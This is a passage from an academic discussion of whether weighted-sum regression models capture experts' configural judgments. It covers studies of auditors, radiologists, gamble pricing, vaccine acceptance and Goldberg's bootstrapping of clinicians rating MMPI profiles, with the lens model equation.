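Brown and Solomon also argued that a small share of variance is a poor reason to dismiss an interaction. Most interactions change how strongly a cue affects the judgment without reversing its effect, which limits how much variance they can explain. Suppose two cues have main effects of a and b and an interaction of i, all positive. The first cue has an effect of a + i in half the cases and a − i in the other half. Its effect keeps the same direction only if i is no larger than a, and the second cue's does so only if i is no larger than b. An interaction that reverses neither cue therefore cannot explain more variance than the weaker cue does on its own.

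An auditor who considered the second check worthless once the first was done would reach this limit. The two main effects and the interaction would be equal in size, so a weighted sum would account for two-thirds of the variance, as it did with the pneumonia tree, even though the rule is entirely configural.

Brown and Solomon preferred to measure how much a model's predictions change when the interaction is left out. The average change was 8.8 points on the 100-point scale for all 45 auditors, and 15.7 points for the 20% with the largest changes. For this 20%, the full model predicted a risk rating of 18 when both checks had been done, while the model without the interaction predicted 2.5. Underestimating the risk is the more serious error because it may lead an auditor to miss a false account, whereas overestimating it wastes some work.

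The share of variance an interaction explained did not closely track how much dropping it changed the predictions. One auditor's interaction explained only 6.4% of the variance, but dropping it moved the predictions by 11.5 points. For another auditor, the figures were 18.1% and 1.6 points. A share of variance does not reflect how widely a person's ratings are spread, so a small share can amount to many points when the spread is wide.

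The second measure is less of a test than Brown and Solomon suggest. They describe the changes as prediction errors, but they compared the two models with each other, not with the auditors' ratings of new checklists. Removing any interaction changes the predictions by half the interaction's size, so the two models were certain to differ. The measure does express the loss well, in units an auditor can use. Explained variance is a reasonable test of how well a weighted sum reproduces the ratings as a whole, but it can hide a serious error in one kind of case.

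### Cues that somebody has already read

All these experts received their cues ready-made. An actual Standard & Poor's report describes a company's near-term prospects in a paragraph or two about sales, profits, new products and political conditions, but Slovic's brokers saw only the word "good" or "poor". Interpreting the full description may require configural judgment, for example if a new product matters only when the company can afford to market it. Reducing the description to one word may therefore be harder than adding that word to the other cues.

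The objection is stronger for the radiologists, who are trained to read films but got lists of signs instead. Slovic repeats a story about a radiologist famous for diagnostic skill who, when asked why a shadow on an X-ray was a cancer that had spread, answered, "Because it looks like it!" Radiologists' expertise may lie largely in seeing the signs. This seems to have been true of the pathologists in a 1972 study, whose coding of biopsies could predict survival although their overall severity ratings could not.

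In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) doubted that experts read each sign without regard to the rest of the case. They named regression models of how physicians use diagnostic signs among the approaches that assume experts do. If the assumption holds, researchers can study how experts read signs separately from how they combine them. Norman and colleagues tested it with bronchiolitis, a viral lung infection in young children that radiologists recognise from five features on a chest X-ray.

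In their first experiment, three leading paediatric radiologists looked for the five features in 50 films, without any clinical history, and repeated the task a week later. Half the films came from children with bronchiolitis. The radiologists often changed their answers, and the changes on a film tended to be in the same direction. In 16 pairs of readings, a radiologist changed the answer on all five features, and in 14 of these the changes were all towards the disease or all away from it. If the features had changed independently, we would expect this in only one of the 16. The radiologists seem to have formed an overall impression of the film and resolved their doubts about individual features to fit it, although nobody had asked them for a diagnosis.

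The second experiment changed the impression directly, through the history given with each film. Four expert radiologists read 26 ambiguous films, each with a short history. For two of them, the history described a child with fever, cough and rapid breathing. For the other two, the history with the same film described a well child having a routine check before an operation. The radiologists reported about half a feature more per film, out of five features, when the history suggested bronchiolitis. In films of healthy children, the average rose from .67 to 1.36 features. When Norman and colleagues counted only features that the radiologists called definitely present, the effect on the experts was less certain (p = .09). Four first-year residents doing the same task showed a similar rise, and the effect held up under the stricter count when the researchers analysed both groups together.

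The radiologists were not necessarily making a mistake. Many harmless things can make a film look abnormal, and a history that is usually true helps a radiologist decide which faint marks to take seriously. But the reported features are then no longer independent evidence for the diagnosis. A researcher might find that a weighted sum of these features predicted the diagnoses very well, and would not see that the history had already affected every input.

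It is less clear whether the radiologists judged configurally. If a worrying history adds half a feature to any film, the effects of the history and the film simply add together. If the radiologists judged configurally, the history would affect their reading of some films more than others. The history did seem to affect the experts' reports more for films of healthy children than for films of sick ones, but the difference was significant in only some analyses. The residents' reports showed no sign of this difference. A sharper test would pair perfectly clear films with misleading histories, to see whether the history loses its influence when the film leaves no doubt. Norman and colleagues avoided such pairs because the radiologists would probably have realised that someone had tampered with the histories.

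## Artificial judges whose rules are known

A weighted sum may predict a radiologist's or a broker's ratings well because the expert combines the cues in a nearly linear way, or because regression cannot distinguish a configural rule from a linear one. Studying more experts cannot settle this, because nobody knows what rules they follow. At a 1971 conference on medical education, Rorer described a simulation that avoided the problem. A computer rated cases by rules that Rorer and his colleagues had chosen, and they analysed the ratings as if a person had made them.

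### Eleven programmed rules

Each case was an applicant to medical school with three scores, which Rorer suggested thinking of as an admissions test (x), undergraduate grades (y) and an interview (z). Each score ran from 0 to 3. The computer rated all 64 combinations, so the scores were uncorrelated. Six of the eleven rules represented kinds of function researchers had proposed as alternatives to a weighted sum. The other five represented procedures that members of an admissions committee said they used.

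Rorer fitted the ratings with a weighted sum of the scores and with a quadratic model, which also included the square of each score and the product of each pair. The table gives the multiple correlations when the computer applied each rule without error.

| Rule | Weighted sum | Quadratic model |
|---|---|---|
| x + 2y + 3z | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x² + y² | .96 | 1.00 |
| xy | .88 | 1.00 |
| (x + y)² | .96 | 1.00 |
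| y² if x is 0 or 1, otherwise z | .71 | .93 |
| Lookup table with six possible ratings | .85 | .88 |
| Committee: the lowest score | .75 | .94 |
| Committee: how many scores are 2 or 3 | .89 | .89 |
| Committee: high if any score is 3 and none is 0, low if any is 0 and none is 3, otherwise middle | .85 | .85 |
| Committee: the first score of 0 or 3 decides; if there is none, the total decides | .81 | .81 |
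| Committee: the first score of 0 or 3 decides; if there is none, the rating is middling | .82 | .82 |

Not all of these rules are configural. Counting the scores of 2 or 3, for example, applies a curvilinear function to each score and adds the results. But the committee's rules can lead to very different decisions. An applicant with two scores of 3 and one of 0 gets the worst possible rating under the lowest-score rule, a good one under the counting rule, and a middling one under the rule in the next row.

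Rorer concluded that a weighted sum closely approximates all the rules except the sequential ones, which consult one score before deciding what to do with the next. The table supports a weaker conclusion. A weighted sum fits the lowest-score rule, which is not sequential, worse than it fits either of the committee's sequential rules, and leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained. The sum can also put applicants in the wrong order. The lowest-score rule gives a rating of 1 to an applicant with scores of 1, 1 and 1, and a rating of 0 to an applicant with 3, 3 and 0, but the best-fitting sum predicts .13 for the first and .99 for the second.

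### Why a weighted sum fits a product

The rule xy is configural in every case, because the effect of each score is proportional to the other. The fit of .88 follows from simple algebra. Both scores have a mean of 1.5, so write x as 1.5 + u and y as 1.5 + v, where u and v are the distances from the mean. Then:

xy = 2.25 + 1.5u + 1.5v + uv

The first three terms form a weighted sum, and only the last is an interaction. Variation here means the sum of squared deviations from the mean over the 64 cases. The squares of u add up to 80, so the term 1.5u contributes 1.5² × 80 = 180, and 1.5v contributes another 180. The squares of uv add up to 100, which is the interaction's contribution. These contributions don't overlap because every combination of scores occurs equally often. The weighted sum accounts for 360 of the total 460, or 78%, which gives a correlation of √.78 = .88.

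As with Goldsmith and Schvaneveldt's cues, the result depends on how far the scores are from zero. If they ran from 1 to 4 instead, the fit would be .95.

A small interaction is therefore poor evidence that a judge is mostly linear. Under the rule (x + y)², the effect of each score again depends on the other in every case, but the interaction explains only 6% of the variance. So the interactions that Slovic found for the two brokers, which explained 7% and 5% of the variance, could come from a rule that is configural in every case.

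### Reversals, correlated cues and missing products

Under most of Rorer's rules, a higher score never lowers the rating. Each score therefore has an average effect in one direction, which a weighted sum can capture even if the size of the effect varies. The sum fits even better when scores are positively correlated, as real applicants' scores tend to be. Rorer noted that a committee's choice of rule makes little difference when an applicant's scores are all high or all low.

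The effect of correlation between measures on the linear fit can be large. Suppose that half the applicants came from the original 64 combinations and the other half had the same score on all three measures, so that any two measures correlated at .5. The linear fit would rise from .75 to .83 for the lowest-score rule and from .88 to .91 for the product. The rules would be the same, but fewer applicants would have the uneven scores that distinguish these rules from a weighted sum.

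Crossover interactions have the opposite effect. Rorer's example was a committee that looked for men with high test scores and women with low ones. If the two preferences were equally strong and there were as many women as men, the test score would have no average effect, and the linear fit would be zero.

The rule with the lowest fit in the table, .71, contains a partial reversal of this kind. When x rises from 1 to 2, the rating switches from y² to z. An applicant with y = 3 and z = 0 drops from 9 to 0, while one with y = 0 and z = 3 rises from 0 to 3. Interactions account for about 44% of the variance in these ratings.

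A simulation can't show which rules people use, so Rorer's conclusion about human judges depends on his view that such reversals are rare outside stock-market indicators like the brokers' trading volume. The absence of reversals also doesn't guarantee that a linear model will fit well, as the lowest-score rule shows.

The quadratic model can miss configural rules too. Under the committee's last rule, the grades matter only if the test score is 1 or 2. Interactions account for a quarter of the variance in these ratings, but adding squares and products does not improve the fit at all. A product term allows the effect of grades to grow or shrink steadily as the test score rises, whereas under this rule the effect is present in the middle of the range and absent at both ends. An analysis of variance on all 64 cases would detect the pattern, but a researcher who compared only the two regressions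 would miss it.

### Adding inconsistency

Rorer also added random error to the ratings until two sets of ratings of the same cases correlated at about .60. The best possible model would then correlate with either set at √.60, or .77. He fitted the models to one set and tested them on the other. For the product rule, the weighted sum correlated with the test set at .68 and the quadratic model at .76. For the lowest-score rule, the correlations were .58 and .73.

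Rorer expected most of the interactions to lose statistical significance at realistic levels of error, and argued that researchers would usually have to settle for the linear model because it is simpler. That is reasonable for (x + y)², where the two models reached .72 and .74, but less convincing for the lowest-score rule, where the gap between the models remained wide despite the noise.

Despite the error, regression recovered most of the linear part of a rule. A weighted sum fitted to the noisy ratings correlated at .74 with the lowest-score rule itself, and the highest correlation any weighted sum could have reached was .75. For nine of the 11 rules, the fitted sum predicted the second set of ratings better than the first set did. This happens whenever a rule's linear fit is higher than the square root of the reliability, here .77, which is why bootstrapping can work even when the judge's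 rule is not linear.

### People trained on a configural rule

A computer applies its rule perfectly unless somebody adds error. In 1961 D. B. Yntema and W. S. Torgerson reported an experiment in which people had to learn a configural rule that the experimenters had devised. According to Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the participants judged objects that varied in size, shape and colour. They saw all 180 possible combinations repeatedly and were told the correct answer after each judgment. By the end of training, one participant's judgments correlated at .84 with the correct answers, while a linear model of those judgments correlated at .89 with the correct answers.

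Goldberg considered this extremely compelling evidence for the model, because the true rule was known to be configural. But the model's success also means that the rule was close to linear for these objects. If a weighted sum correlated at .89 with the correct answers, it accounted for 79% of their variance.

The participant may have learned the configural part of the rule despite this result. Someone who had learned the rule perfectly but applied it with a reliability of about .71 would also score .84, the square root of .71. A linear model of that person would lose the configural part but remove the inconsistency, and could easily score higher than the person. These figures describe only one participant.

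Edgell and colleagues measured people's use of configural information separately from their accuracy. When one flu symptom changed the meaning of just one other, the students in their study used this interaction less than a single cue of equal validity. In a third condition, one symptom indicated which of the other two to rely on. If that symptom had one value, the first of the others was highly informative and the second was useless; if it had the other value, the reverse was true.

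The students used each of the two interactions in this task more than they used the single interaction in the simpler conditions. The average weight was .11 for each interaction, compared with .04 and .07. Each of the two informative symptoms had a weight of .16. Weights of .20 for both interactions and both symptoms would have matched the actual probabilities. Edgell and colleagues had predicted the greater use of interactions because they thought this kind of task was more natural. For example, a physician may notice one symptom and then ask about a second but not a third.

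Interactions accounted for half of the variation in the probability of flu 1, but for a student with exactly these average weights, they would account for about a third of the systematic variation in the diagnoses. The students had learned to judge configurally, but their judgments were still more linear than the task. Edgell and colleagues report similar results from earlier experiments. People used configural information less as the task became more complex, and much more when the cues formed a unified whole.

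### When the wrong model correlates better

Rorer showed that a linear model can correlate highly with judgments made by another rule. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, used two sets of invented, error-free data to show that such a model can even correlate more highly with the judgments than a model of the correct form does.

The data in the first set follow this rule, with X₁ running from 1 to 8 and X₂ from 1 to 3:

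J = 30 + (X₁ − 6)(4 − X₂)

The judge's rule multiplies the cues, but a weighted sum correlates .930 with the judgments, while a multiplicative model fitted in the usual way correlates only .899. The usual way is to fit log J = log a + b log X₁ + c log X₂, which assumes that the judge uses the zero points of the printed scales. This judge's zero points are instead 6 for X₁, 4 for X₂ and 30 for the judgment, and the multiplicative model fits perfectly when the scales are adjusted to match.

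This example also qualifies Rorer's point about reversals. Raising X₂ raises the judgment when X₁ is below 6 and lowers it when X₁ is 7 or 8, so the rule has a crossover interaction. The linear fit is still .930 because the reversal affects only a quarter of the cases and is small in those. A crossover greatly weakens the linear fit only if the reversed effects are large or common enough to cancel much of the effects in the other cases.

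In the second set, the judgment rises by one point each time either cue doubles, whatever the value of the other. The judgments are perfectly additive, but the multiplicative model correlates with them at .998 and the weighted sum at only .933. The weighted sum does worse because it assumes that the judgment rises in a straight line with each cue, when it actually follows a curve.

Researchers inferred how people think by comparing how well different models correlated with their judgments. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn asked 37 people to rank hypothetical jobs. A multiplicative model correlated better than a linear one with the rankings of 32 of them, which Einhorn took as evidence of a conjunctive strategy. Birnbaum pointed out that people often respond to amounts such as incomes roughly in proportion to their logarithms. In that case, the multiplicative model could correlate better even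 if people added up the attractions of each job.

Goldberg suggested comparing more models. A logarithmic model would have fitted Birnbaum's second set perfectly, but none of Goldberg's five models would have identified the rule behind the first. Birnbaum recommended plotting the judgments against one cue, with a separate curve for each value of the other. If the judge adds the cues, the curves are parallel, whatever their shape. The curves cross in the first set and are parallel in the second.

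Anderson (1977), in *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, made the same case with real data. He fitted additive models to the mean judgments from five experiments in which the curves were not parallel. The models correlated with the data at .964 to .9997. In one of the experiments, people gave numerical ratings of the average greyness of two chips. The additive model correlated with their judgments at .983, although the gap between the curves was more than twice as wide at one end of the plot as at the other.

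Such high correlations are easy to get because almost any sensible model predicts low responses to low cues and high responses to high ones. When a researcher fits an additive model to a factorial design, the squared correlation is the share of the systematic variance due to main effects, and the remainder is due to interactions. Anderson argued that the test of an additive model is whether this remainder, however small, is larger than chance. That same year, Anderson and James Shanteau criticised relying on correlations as "weak inference". Anderson reports that they had found comparable correlations even in data with substantial crossover interactions.

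Whether this counts against Rorer depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the aim is to predict a judge's ratings, a correlation of .98 is very good, and the rule behind the ratings may not matter. But the correlation can't show that the judge adds the cues.

Departures from parallel curves need interpretation too. In the greyness experiment, ordinary ratings of the same chips gave parallel curves, so Anderson accepted that people had averaged the two chips and that their way of assigning numbers had distorted the result. In an experiment where people judged the heaviness of cylinders of different sizes, the curves departed from parallel at only one point, near the end of the rating scale, and he discounted it. To show that a judge combines cues configurally, a researcher needs a result that no distortion of the response scale could produce.

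### Gambles that no additive rule can order

Birnbaum, Coffey and colleagues (1992), in *Utility Measurement*, found such results in the prices that undergraduates put on gambles. The 133 students each took part in one of two experiments. They judged the highest price a buyer should pay for each gamble, the lowest price a seller should accept, and a fair price. An additive theory gives each possible prize a value, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the prize's probability, and adds up the products.

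One test held half of each gamble constant. All four gambles in the table have a 50% chance of the prize in the first column.

| Shared 50% chance | Other half of gamble A | Other half of gamble B | Higher average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 50% chance of $8 | 10% chance of $5, 40% chance of $16 | A |
| $0 | 50% chance of $8 | 10% chance of $5, 40% chance of $16 | B |

Under an additive rule, the shared half contributes the same amount to both gambles, so changing it from $80 to $0 cannot change which gamble is worth more. But the order reversed from all three points of view. A distorted response scale can't explain this, because stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change the order of the judgments.

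Birnbaum and colleagues explained the results with configural weights, which depend on how a prize ranks within its gamble. For two equally likely prizes above zero, they estimated weights of .73 on the lower prize and .27 on the higher from the buyer's point of view, and .53 and .47 from the seller's. A 50–50 gamble for $8 or $80 should then be worth about $27 to a buyer, less than the $34 for a 50–50 gamble for $32 or $40. A seller should value the first gamble more, at about $42 compared with $36. The students' prices showed the same reversal.

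An additive theory that allowed the value of money to differ between buyers and sellers still had nearly three times the squared error of the configural model, despite using about four times as many parameters. Birnbaum's invented data had shown, however, that a better fit alone does not establish which rule people use. The change of order when only the shared half changes is stronger evidence, although the configural model predicted that the order would switch when the shared prize was below $20, and it switched above $20.

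These students' judgments would still have looked fairly linear in a regression. If a buyer priced the 20 different 50–50 gambles in one part of the design with weights of exactly .73 and .27, a plain weighted sum of the two dollar amounts would have a linear fit of .96.

Another of the patterns was plainly a mistake, which shows that configural judgment can be real and still make a person less accurate. On average, the students put a higher price on a 95% chance of $96 with nothing otherwise than on a 95% chance of $96 with $24 otherwise, although the second gamble can never pay less. The configural model reproduces this error by giving a prize of zero less weight than a small positive prize. From the seller's point of view, the lower prize gets a weight of .18 if it is zero and .33 if it is $24, which makes the gambles worth $79 and $72. In a later experiment, Birnbaum and a colleague found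 that people rarely chose the worse gamble when they compared the two directly.

### Vaccines with one bad attribute

People also give extra weight to the worst feature when they judge things other than gambles. In the autumn of 2020, before the United States had authorised a COVID-19 vaccine, Birnbaum asked 104 undergraduates how likely they would be to accept a new one (*Multiattribute judgment*, 2021). Each of the 119 vaccine descriptions gave one or more of three attributes: the price, from $20 to $10,000, the worst side effects in trials, and the proportion of vaccinated people who still caught the disease.

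The incomplete descriptions made it possible to distinguish adding from averaging. If people add, a change in price should have the same effect whether or not they also know the risk and the effectiveness. If they average, the effect should shrink as they learn more, because price is then a smaller part of the total. Between 86 and 88 of the 104 students, depending on the attribute, showed a larger effect when they saw the attribute alone than when they saw all three. Most students' judgments therefore fitted averaging better. But a simple average with fixed weights is not configural when the description is complete, since each attribute then has a constant effect.

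The full descriptions also showed that when one attribute was bad, the others made less difference. Birnbaum modelled this by moving some of the weight from the best attribute to the worst. In the averaged data, effectiveness had a weight of .17 when it was a vaccine's best attribute, .38 when it was neither the best nor the worst, and .59 when it was the worst. When he fitted the model to each student separately, 83 of the 104 gave extra weight to the worst attribute.

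A distorted response scale could produce this pattern. If students were reluctant to use the top of the scale unless a vaccine seemed excellent, good attributes would appear to matter more in combination even if the students averaged them with fixed weights. The vaccine data alone can't exclude this, and Birnbaum relied on earlier experiments with similar tasks to argue against it.

In one experiment, people rated how much they would like someone described by two adjectives. The pattern remained when they rated dislike, when they had 20 rating categories, and when they drew lines instead of giving numbers. In another experiment, people rated differences in likeableness. They rated the difference between an understanding person and an obnoxious one about twice as large when both were loyal as when both were malicious. If people added or averaged the adjectives with fixed weights, the difference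 would be the same in both cases.

People also said how much they would pay to exchange one 50–50 gamble for another. They would pay an average of $54.81 to raise one prize from $8 to $92 when the other prize was $100, but only $26.81 when the other prize was $6. They would thus pay more when the prize being raised was the worse of the two. Changing the judge's point of view could also reverse the pattern. When people judged the prices of used cars from two estimates of their value, they gave more weight to the lower estimate as buyers and to the higher one as sellers.

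The judges in the gamble and vaccine experiments were students, and the pattern doesn't require expertise. Someone who worries most about the worst feature can apply that rule to a car, a vaccine or a person without knowing much about any of them. Ganzach's clinicians did something similar when they gave extra weight to the scores that suggested the most serious illness. Psychologist D described a different kind of configural judgment, in which particular pairs of scales had a special meaning that only someone trained on the test would know.

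## Twenty-nine clinicians against linear models of themselves

In the mid-1950s Meehl had clinical psychologists rate MMPI profiles, which provided the data to test his prediction about skilled clinicians. Meehl, quoted by Goldberg, explained that he chose the diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis as the task because people who worked with the test regarded the difference between the two kinds of profile as "highly configural in character".

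### The profiles and the ratings

The profiles came from 861 men at seven hospitals and clinics across the United States, and 47% of the men had been diagnosed with psychosis. Each profile had 11 scores. Three measure how the patient approached the test, and the other eight measure kinds of psychological disturbance.

Of the 29 clinicians, 13 were staff psychologists and 16 were trainees. According to Ganzach, they knew that every patient was a man under psychiatric care with one of the two diagnoses, but not how common psychosis was. They sorted the profiles from each hospital or clinic into 11 steps, from least to most psychotic, and had to make the ratings form a bell curve.

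Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between a clinician's ratings and the diagnoses, with psychosis scored as 1 and neurosis as 0. The typical clinician's correlation was .28. With that correlation, if the ratings within each group were roughly bell-shaped, a psychotic patient would get a higher rating than a neurotic one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Staff psychologists averaged .285 and trainees .281.

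Goldberg's statistical formula for the same task adds three scales (Lie, Paranoia and Schizophrenia) and subtracts two (Hysteria and Psychasthenia, which measures anxiety and obsessive doubt). It correlated at .44 with the diagnoses, which corresponds to ordering about 76% of pairs correctly, while the best of the 29 clinicians reached .39. The formula's advantage does not seem to come from being tailored to Meehl's patients. In *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, Ganzach (1998) fitted weights for the same five scales to 402 other patients and also obtained .44 when he applied them to Meehl's 861.

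Developing such a formula requires knowing the diagnoses of some patients. Goldberg was interested in situations where outcomes are rarely available. For example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre assesses callers but only occasionally learns what happened to them. A linear model of the psychologist requires only the psychologist's judgments. Goldberg used Meehl's data, where the diagnoses were known, to test whether such a model would be more accurate than the clinician it modelled.

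### The lens model equation

Goldberg worked out when the model should win from an equation that divides a judge's accuracy into a linear and a nonlinear part. Its name comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured the cues as a lens between a person and the thing the person is trying to perceive. According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, Hammond and his colleagues introduced the equation in 1964, and L. R. Tucker simplified it the same year:

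r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The table defines each term and gives Goldberg's values for all 861 profiles. The last column gives the values for what Goldberg called the composite judge, whose ratings are the averages of the 29 clinicians' ratings.

| Term | What it measures | Typical clinician | Composite judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_a, accuracy | Correlation between the judgments and the criterion | .28 | .35 |
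| R_e, linear predictability of the criterion | Multiple correlation between the cues and the criterion | .46 | .46 |
| R_s, linear fit | Multiple correlation between the cues and the judgments | .77 | .89 |
| G, linear agreement | Correlation between the predictions of the two linear models | .68 | .72 |
| C, nonlinear accuracy | Correlation between what the two linear models miss | .08 | .13 |

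The equation is derived by fitting one weighted sum of the cues to the judgments and another to the criterion. Each judgment and each diagnosis then consists of a predicted part and a leftover. Regression makes a leftover uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with any weighted sum of the cues. So the leftover from the judgments is uncorrelated with the predicted diagnoses, and the leftover from the diagnoses is uncorrelated with the predicted judgments.

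That leaves two ways for judgments and diagnoses to correlate. Their predicted parts can correlate, which gives the first term, or their leftover parts can, which gives the second. The other factors in each term are the sizes of these parts. For example, if the judgments have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation is R_s for their predicted part and √(1 − R_s²) for their leftover part.

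Dhami and Mumpower describe R_e as an upper limit on accuracy, which is true only if the judge has no valid nonlinear knowledge. For Goldsmith and Schvaneveldt's purely configural criterion, R_e is 0, but a judge who multiplied the two cues correctly would have a C of 1 and be perfectly accurate. Meehl in effect expected skilled clinicians to exceed R_e.

### When the model beats the judge

A linear model of the judge is perfectly linear, so its accuracy can be found by setting R_s to 1, as *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* explains. The second term disappears, and the model's accuracy is:

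r_m = G·R_e

Subtracting the judge's accuracy gives the model's gain:

r_m − r_a = G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The model is therefore more accurate than the judge when:

G·R_e·(1 − R_s) > C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses because the ratings depart from the weighted sum, and the right side is the accuracy the judge gains because some of those departures are correct. If R_s is close to 1, both sides are close to zero and the judge and the model are almost equally accurate. If the criterion is an exact weighted sum of the cues, the right side is zero, and the model is more accurate unless the judge is perfectly linear or has no accuracy.

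Goldberg saw the departures mainly as random error from boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction. The condition doesn't require them to be random, because a consistent configural rule unrelated to the diagnosis would also lower the clinician's accuracy. His comparison included no repeated ratings of the same profiles, so it can't show how much of the departure was inconsistency and how much was a rule that didn't work.

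For the typical clinician, the left side is .68 × .46 × .23, or .072, and the right side is .08 × .89 × .64, or .046. The model should therefore be more accurate by about .03, and it was, at .31 compared with the clinician's .28. A nonlinear accuracy of about .13 would have cancelled the gain.

The same figures show what happened to the advantage that Meehl expected.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of the 11 scales | .46 |
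| Weighted sum with the typical clinician's weights | .31 |
| Linear part of the clinician's own accuracy | .24 |
| Linear and nonlinear parts together | .29 |

(The last figure differs from the actual .28 because of rounding.) The typical clinician lost about .15 through poor weights and another .07 through departures from the weighted sum, and regained only about .05 through the nonlinear part of the judgments. Some of that .05 may not be configural, because C also includes valid curvilinear use of a single scale.

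The clinicians' weights reduced their accuracy twice as much as their departures from the linear models did, and a model of the clinician does not correct the weights. This is why the model improved on the clinician by .03, while Goldberg's formula improved on the clinician by .16.

### Tests on new cases

Across all 861 profiles, 25 of the 29 models (86%) were more accurate than the clinicians they modeled. The largest gain was .07 and the largest loss was .01. The most accurate model, at .43, was based on one of the better clinicians, but not the best.

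Goldberg had compared these models with the clinicians on the same profiles he used to fit them. To check for overfitting, he refitted each model to part of the profiles and compared it with its clinician on the rest. He repeated this with each part in turn and averaged the results.

| Profiles used to fit each model | Profiles used for the comparison | Models that beat their clinician | Average gain |
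|---|---|---|---|
| 861 | The same 861 | 86% | .03 |
| 430 | 431 | 86% | .03 |
| 215 | 646 | 79% | .02 |
| 123 | 738 | 79% | .02 |
| 86 | 775 | 72% | .02 |

A clinician would thus have had to rate only 86 profiles for the model to have a good chance of doing slightly better than the clinician on the next 775. The method worked less well with very few profiles in a separate analysis of the 200 profiles from one setting, where the clinicians were most accurate. When Goldberg fitted the models to all 200 profiles, all 29 were more accurate than their clinicians. When he fitted them to 66, 97% were more accurate on new profiles, but this fell to 62% when he used only 33, or three for each weight.

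Goldberg reported that the models' 25 wins out of 29 would be very unlikely by chance (p < .001). That calculation treats the clinicians as 29 independent tests, but they all rated the same patients. If weighted sums happened to work well for these patients, nearly all the models would benefit. The result is good evidence that models of other clinicians would also outperform them on these patients, but weaker evidence that they would do so on other patients.

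### What the clinicians' weights contributed

Goldberg attributed the gain to the linear model keeping the clinician's strategy while removing the error in applying it. Dawes (1979) pointed out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that beating the clinician is not enough to establish this, because any weighted sum is perfectly consistent. One should also ask whether the clinician's weights are better than weights from another source.

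Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 models with random weights for the same task. They standardised the scales, decided in advance whether each should count for or against psychosis, and chose the size of each weight at random. These models had an average accuracy of .30, almost the same as the .31 for models of the clinicians. A model that weighted every scale equally reached .34, and only five of the 29 clinicians were more accurate.

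Random weights can do this well because changing the weights in a sum often changes its results only moderately. Dawes gives the example of two uncorrelated cues, X and Y. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y give the cues opposite relative weights, yet they correlate at .80. If the cues are positively correlated, the correlation between the sums is higher.

This leaves Goldberg's practical result intact, since the models beat the clinicians without using any diagnoses. But it makes the models less impressive as a record of expertise, because almost everything useful in them could have come from knowing whether a high score on each scale makes a diagnosis more or less likely. That knowledge matters, and Dawes credits experts with it, but it falls well short of the subtle reading of patterns that Meehl had in mind.

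### The average of all 29 clinicians

Averaging the clinicians' ratings is another way to remove random error, and it worked better than modelling them one at a time.

| | Ratings | Linear model of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Typical clinician | .28 | .31 |
| Composite judge | .35 | .33 |

Modelling helped the typical clinician but not the composite. For the composite, the left side of Goldberg's condition is .72 × .46 × .11, or .036, and the right side is .13 × .89 × .45, or .052. The model's validity is therefore about .02 lower than the composite's.

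Averaging halved the left side, from .072 to .036, because it had already removed much of the error that a model would remove. The right side rose only slightly, from .046 to .052. A linear model discards everything that isn't linear, valid or not, while averaging mainly discards differences between clinicians and keeps what they have in common.

The clinicians evidently had something nonlinear in common. The linear fit of their composite ratings was .89. If each clinician's departures from the weighted sum had been unrelated to everyone else's, averaging 29 sets of ratings would have almost eliminated them, and the fit would have been about .98, even if the clinicians' linear models correlated with one another at only .5.

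The sorting procedure may explain part of this. The clinicians had to fit their ratings to the same bell curve for every hospital or clinic, so a profile might get a higher rating among mildly disturbed patients than among severely disturbed ones. One equation for all 861 profiles cannot reproduce that. But when Goldberg analysed each of the seven samples separately, the composite's fit was still only .89 to .96. Random slips by one clinician would not recur in the others, so the clinicians must have shared some response to the profiles that a weighted sum could not express.

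Part of that shared response was also valid. With 861 patients, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about .03, so the composite's nonlinear accuracy of .13 is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the composite was more accurate than its model is much weaker. Two predictors that correlate at .89 can easily differ in accuracy by .02 by chance in a sample this size, so it is safer to say that modelling did not improve the composite than that it made it worse.

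The composite did better than the typical clinician mostly because averaging made the clinicians' linear response more consistent, not because of their shared nonlinear response. The linear part of the equation added about .05 to accuracy, and the nonlinear part added less than .01.

The composite also kept the clinicians' shared mistakes. Its linear agreement with the criterion was .72, only slightly higher than the typical clinician's .68. If all 29 clinicians give too much weight to the same scale, neither averaging their ratings nor modelling them will correct the error.

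Goldberg concluded that pooling may be more powerful than modelling, but noted that it is inefficient, since the composite required nearly 25,000 ratings and every new patient would need 29 more. He suggested fitting a model to the composite once and then using the model alone, which would lose about .02 in accuracy and still do better than the typical clinician. Modelling a single good clinician would take fewer ratings, but he found no reliable way to pick one without knowing the diagnoses. The clinicians with the highest linear fit were no more accurate than the others. Models of clinicians who agreed closely with the composite were about as accurate as the composite, while models of those who agreed with it less were either much better or much worse.

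### Differences between the seven samples

The overall averages hide large differences between the hospitals and clinics. The asterisks in the table mark the samples in which the people who made the diagnoses had not seen the MMPI results.

| Sample | Patients | Typical clinician | Typical model | Composite judge | C for the composite | Goldberg's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | .43 | .42 | .52 | .29 | .39 |
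| B* | 77 | .16 | .18 | .20 | .04 | .45 |
| C | 103 | .26 | .29 | .32 | .08 | .42 |
| D* | 42 | .15 | .25 | .19 | −.28 | .46 |
| E* | 181 | .20 | .13 | .26 | .33 | .27 |
| F | 166 | .20 | .25 | .26 | .04 | .42 |
| G | 200 | .43 | .48 | .51 | .10 | .56 |

The typical model beat the typical clinician in five of the seven samples. Its average gain within samples, weighted by the number of patients, was .016, compared with .028 when Goldberg analysed all the patients together. The sorting procedure may again account for part of the difference. It prevented the clinicians from giving higher ratings overall to a sample with more psychotic patients, whereas a model fitted to all the ratings could do so.

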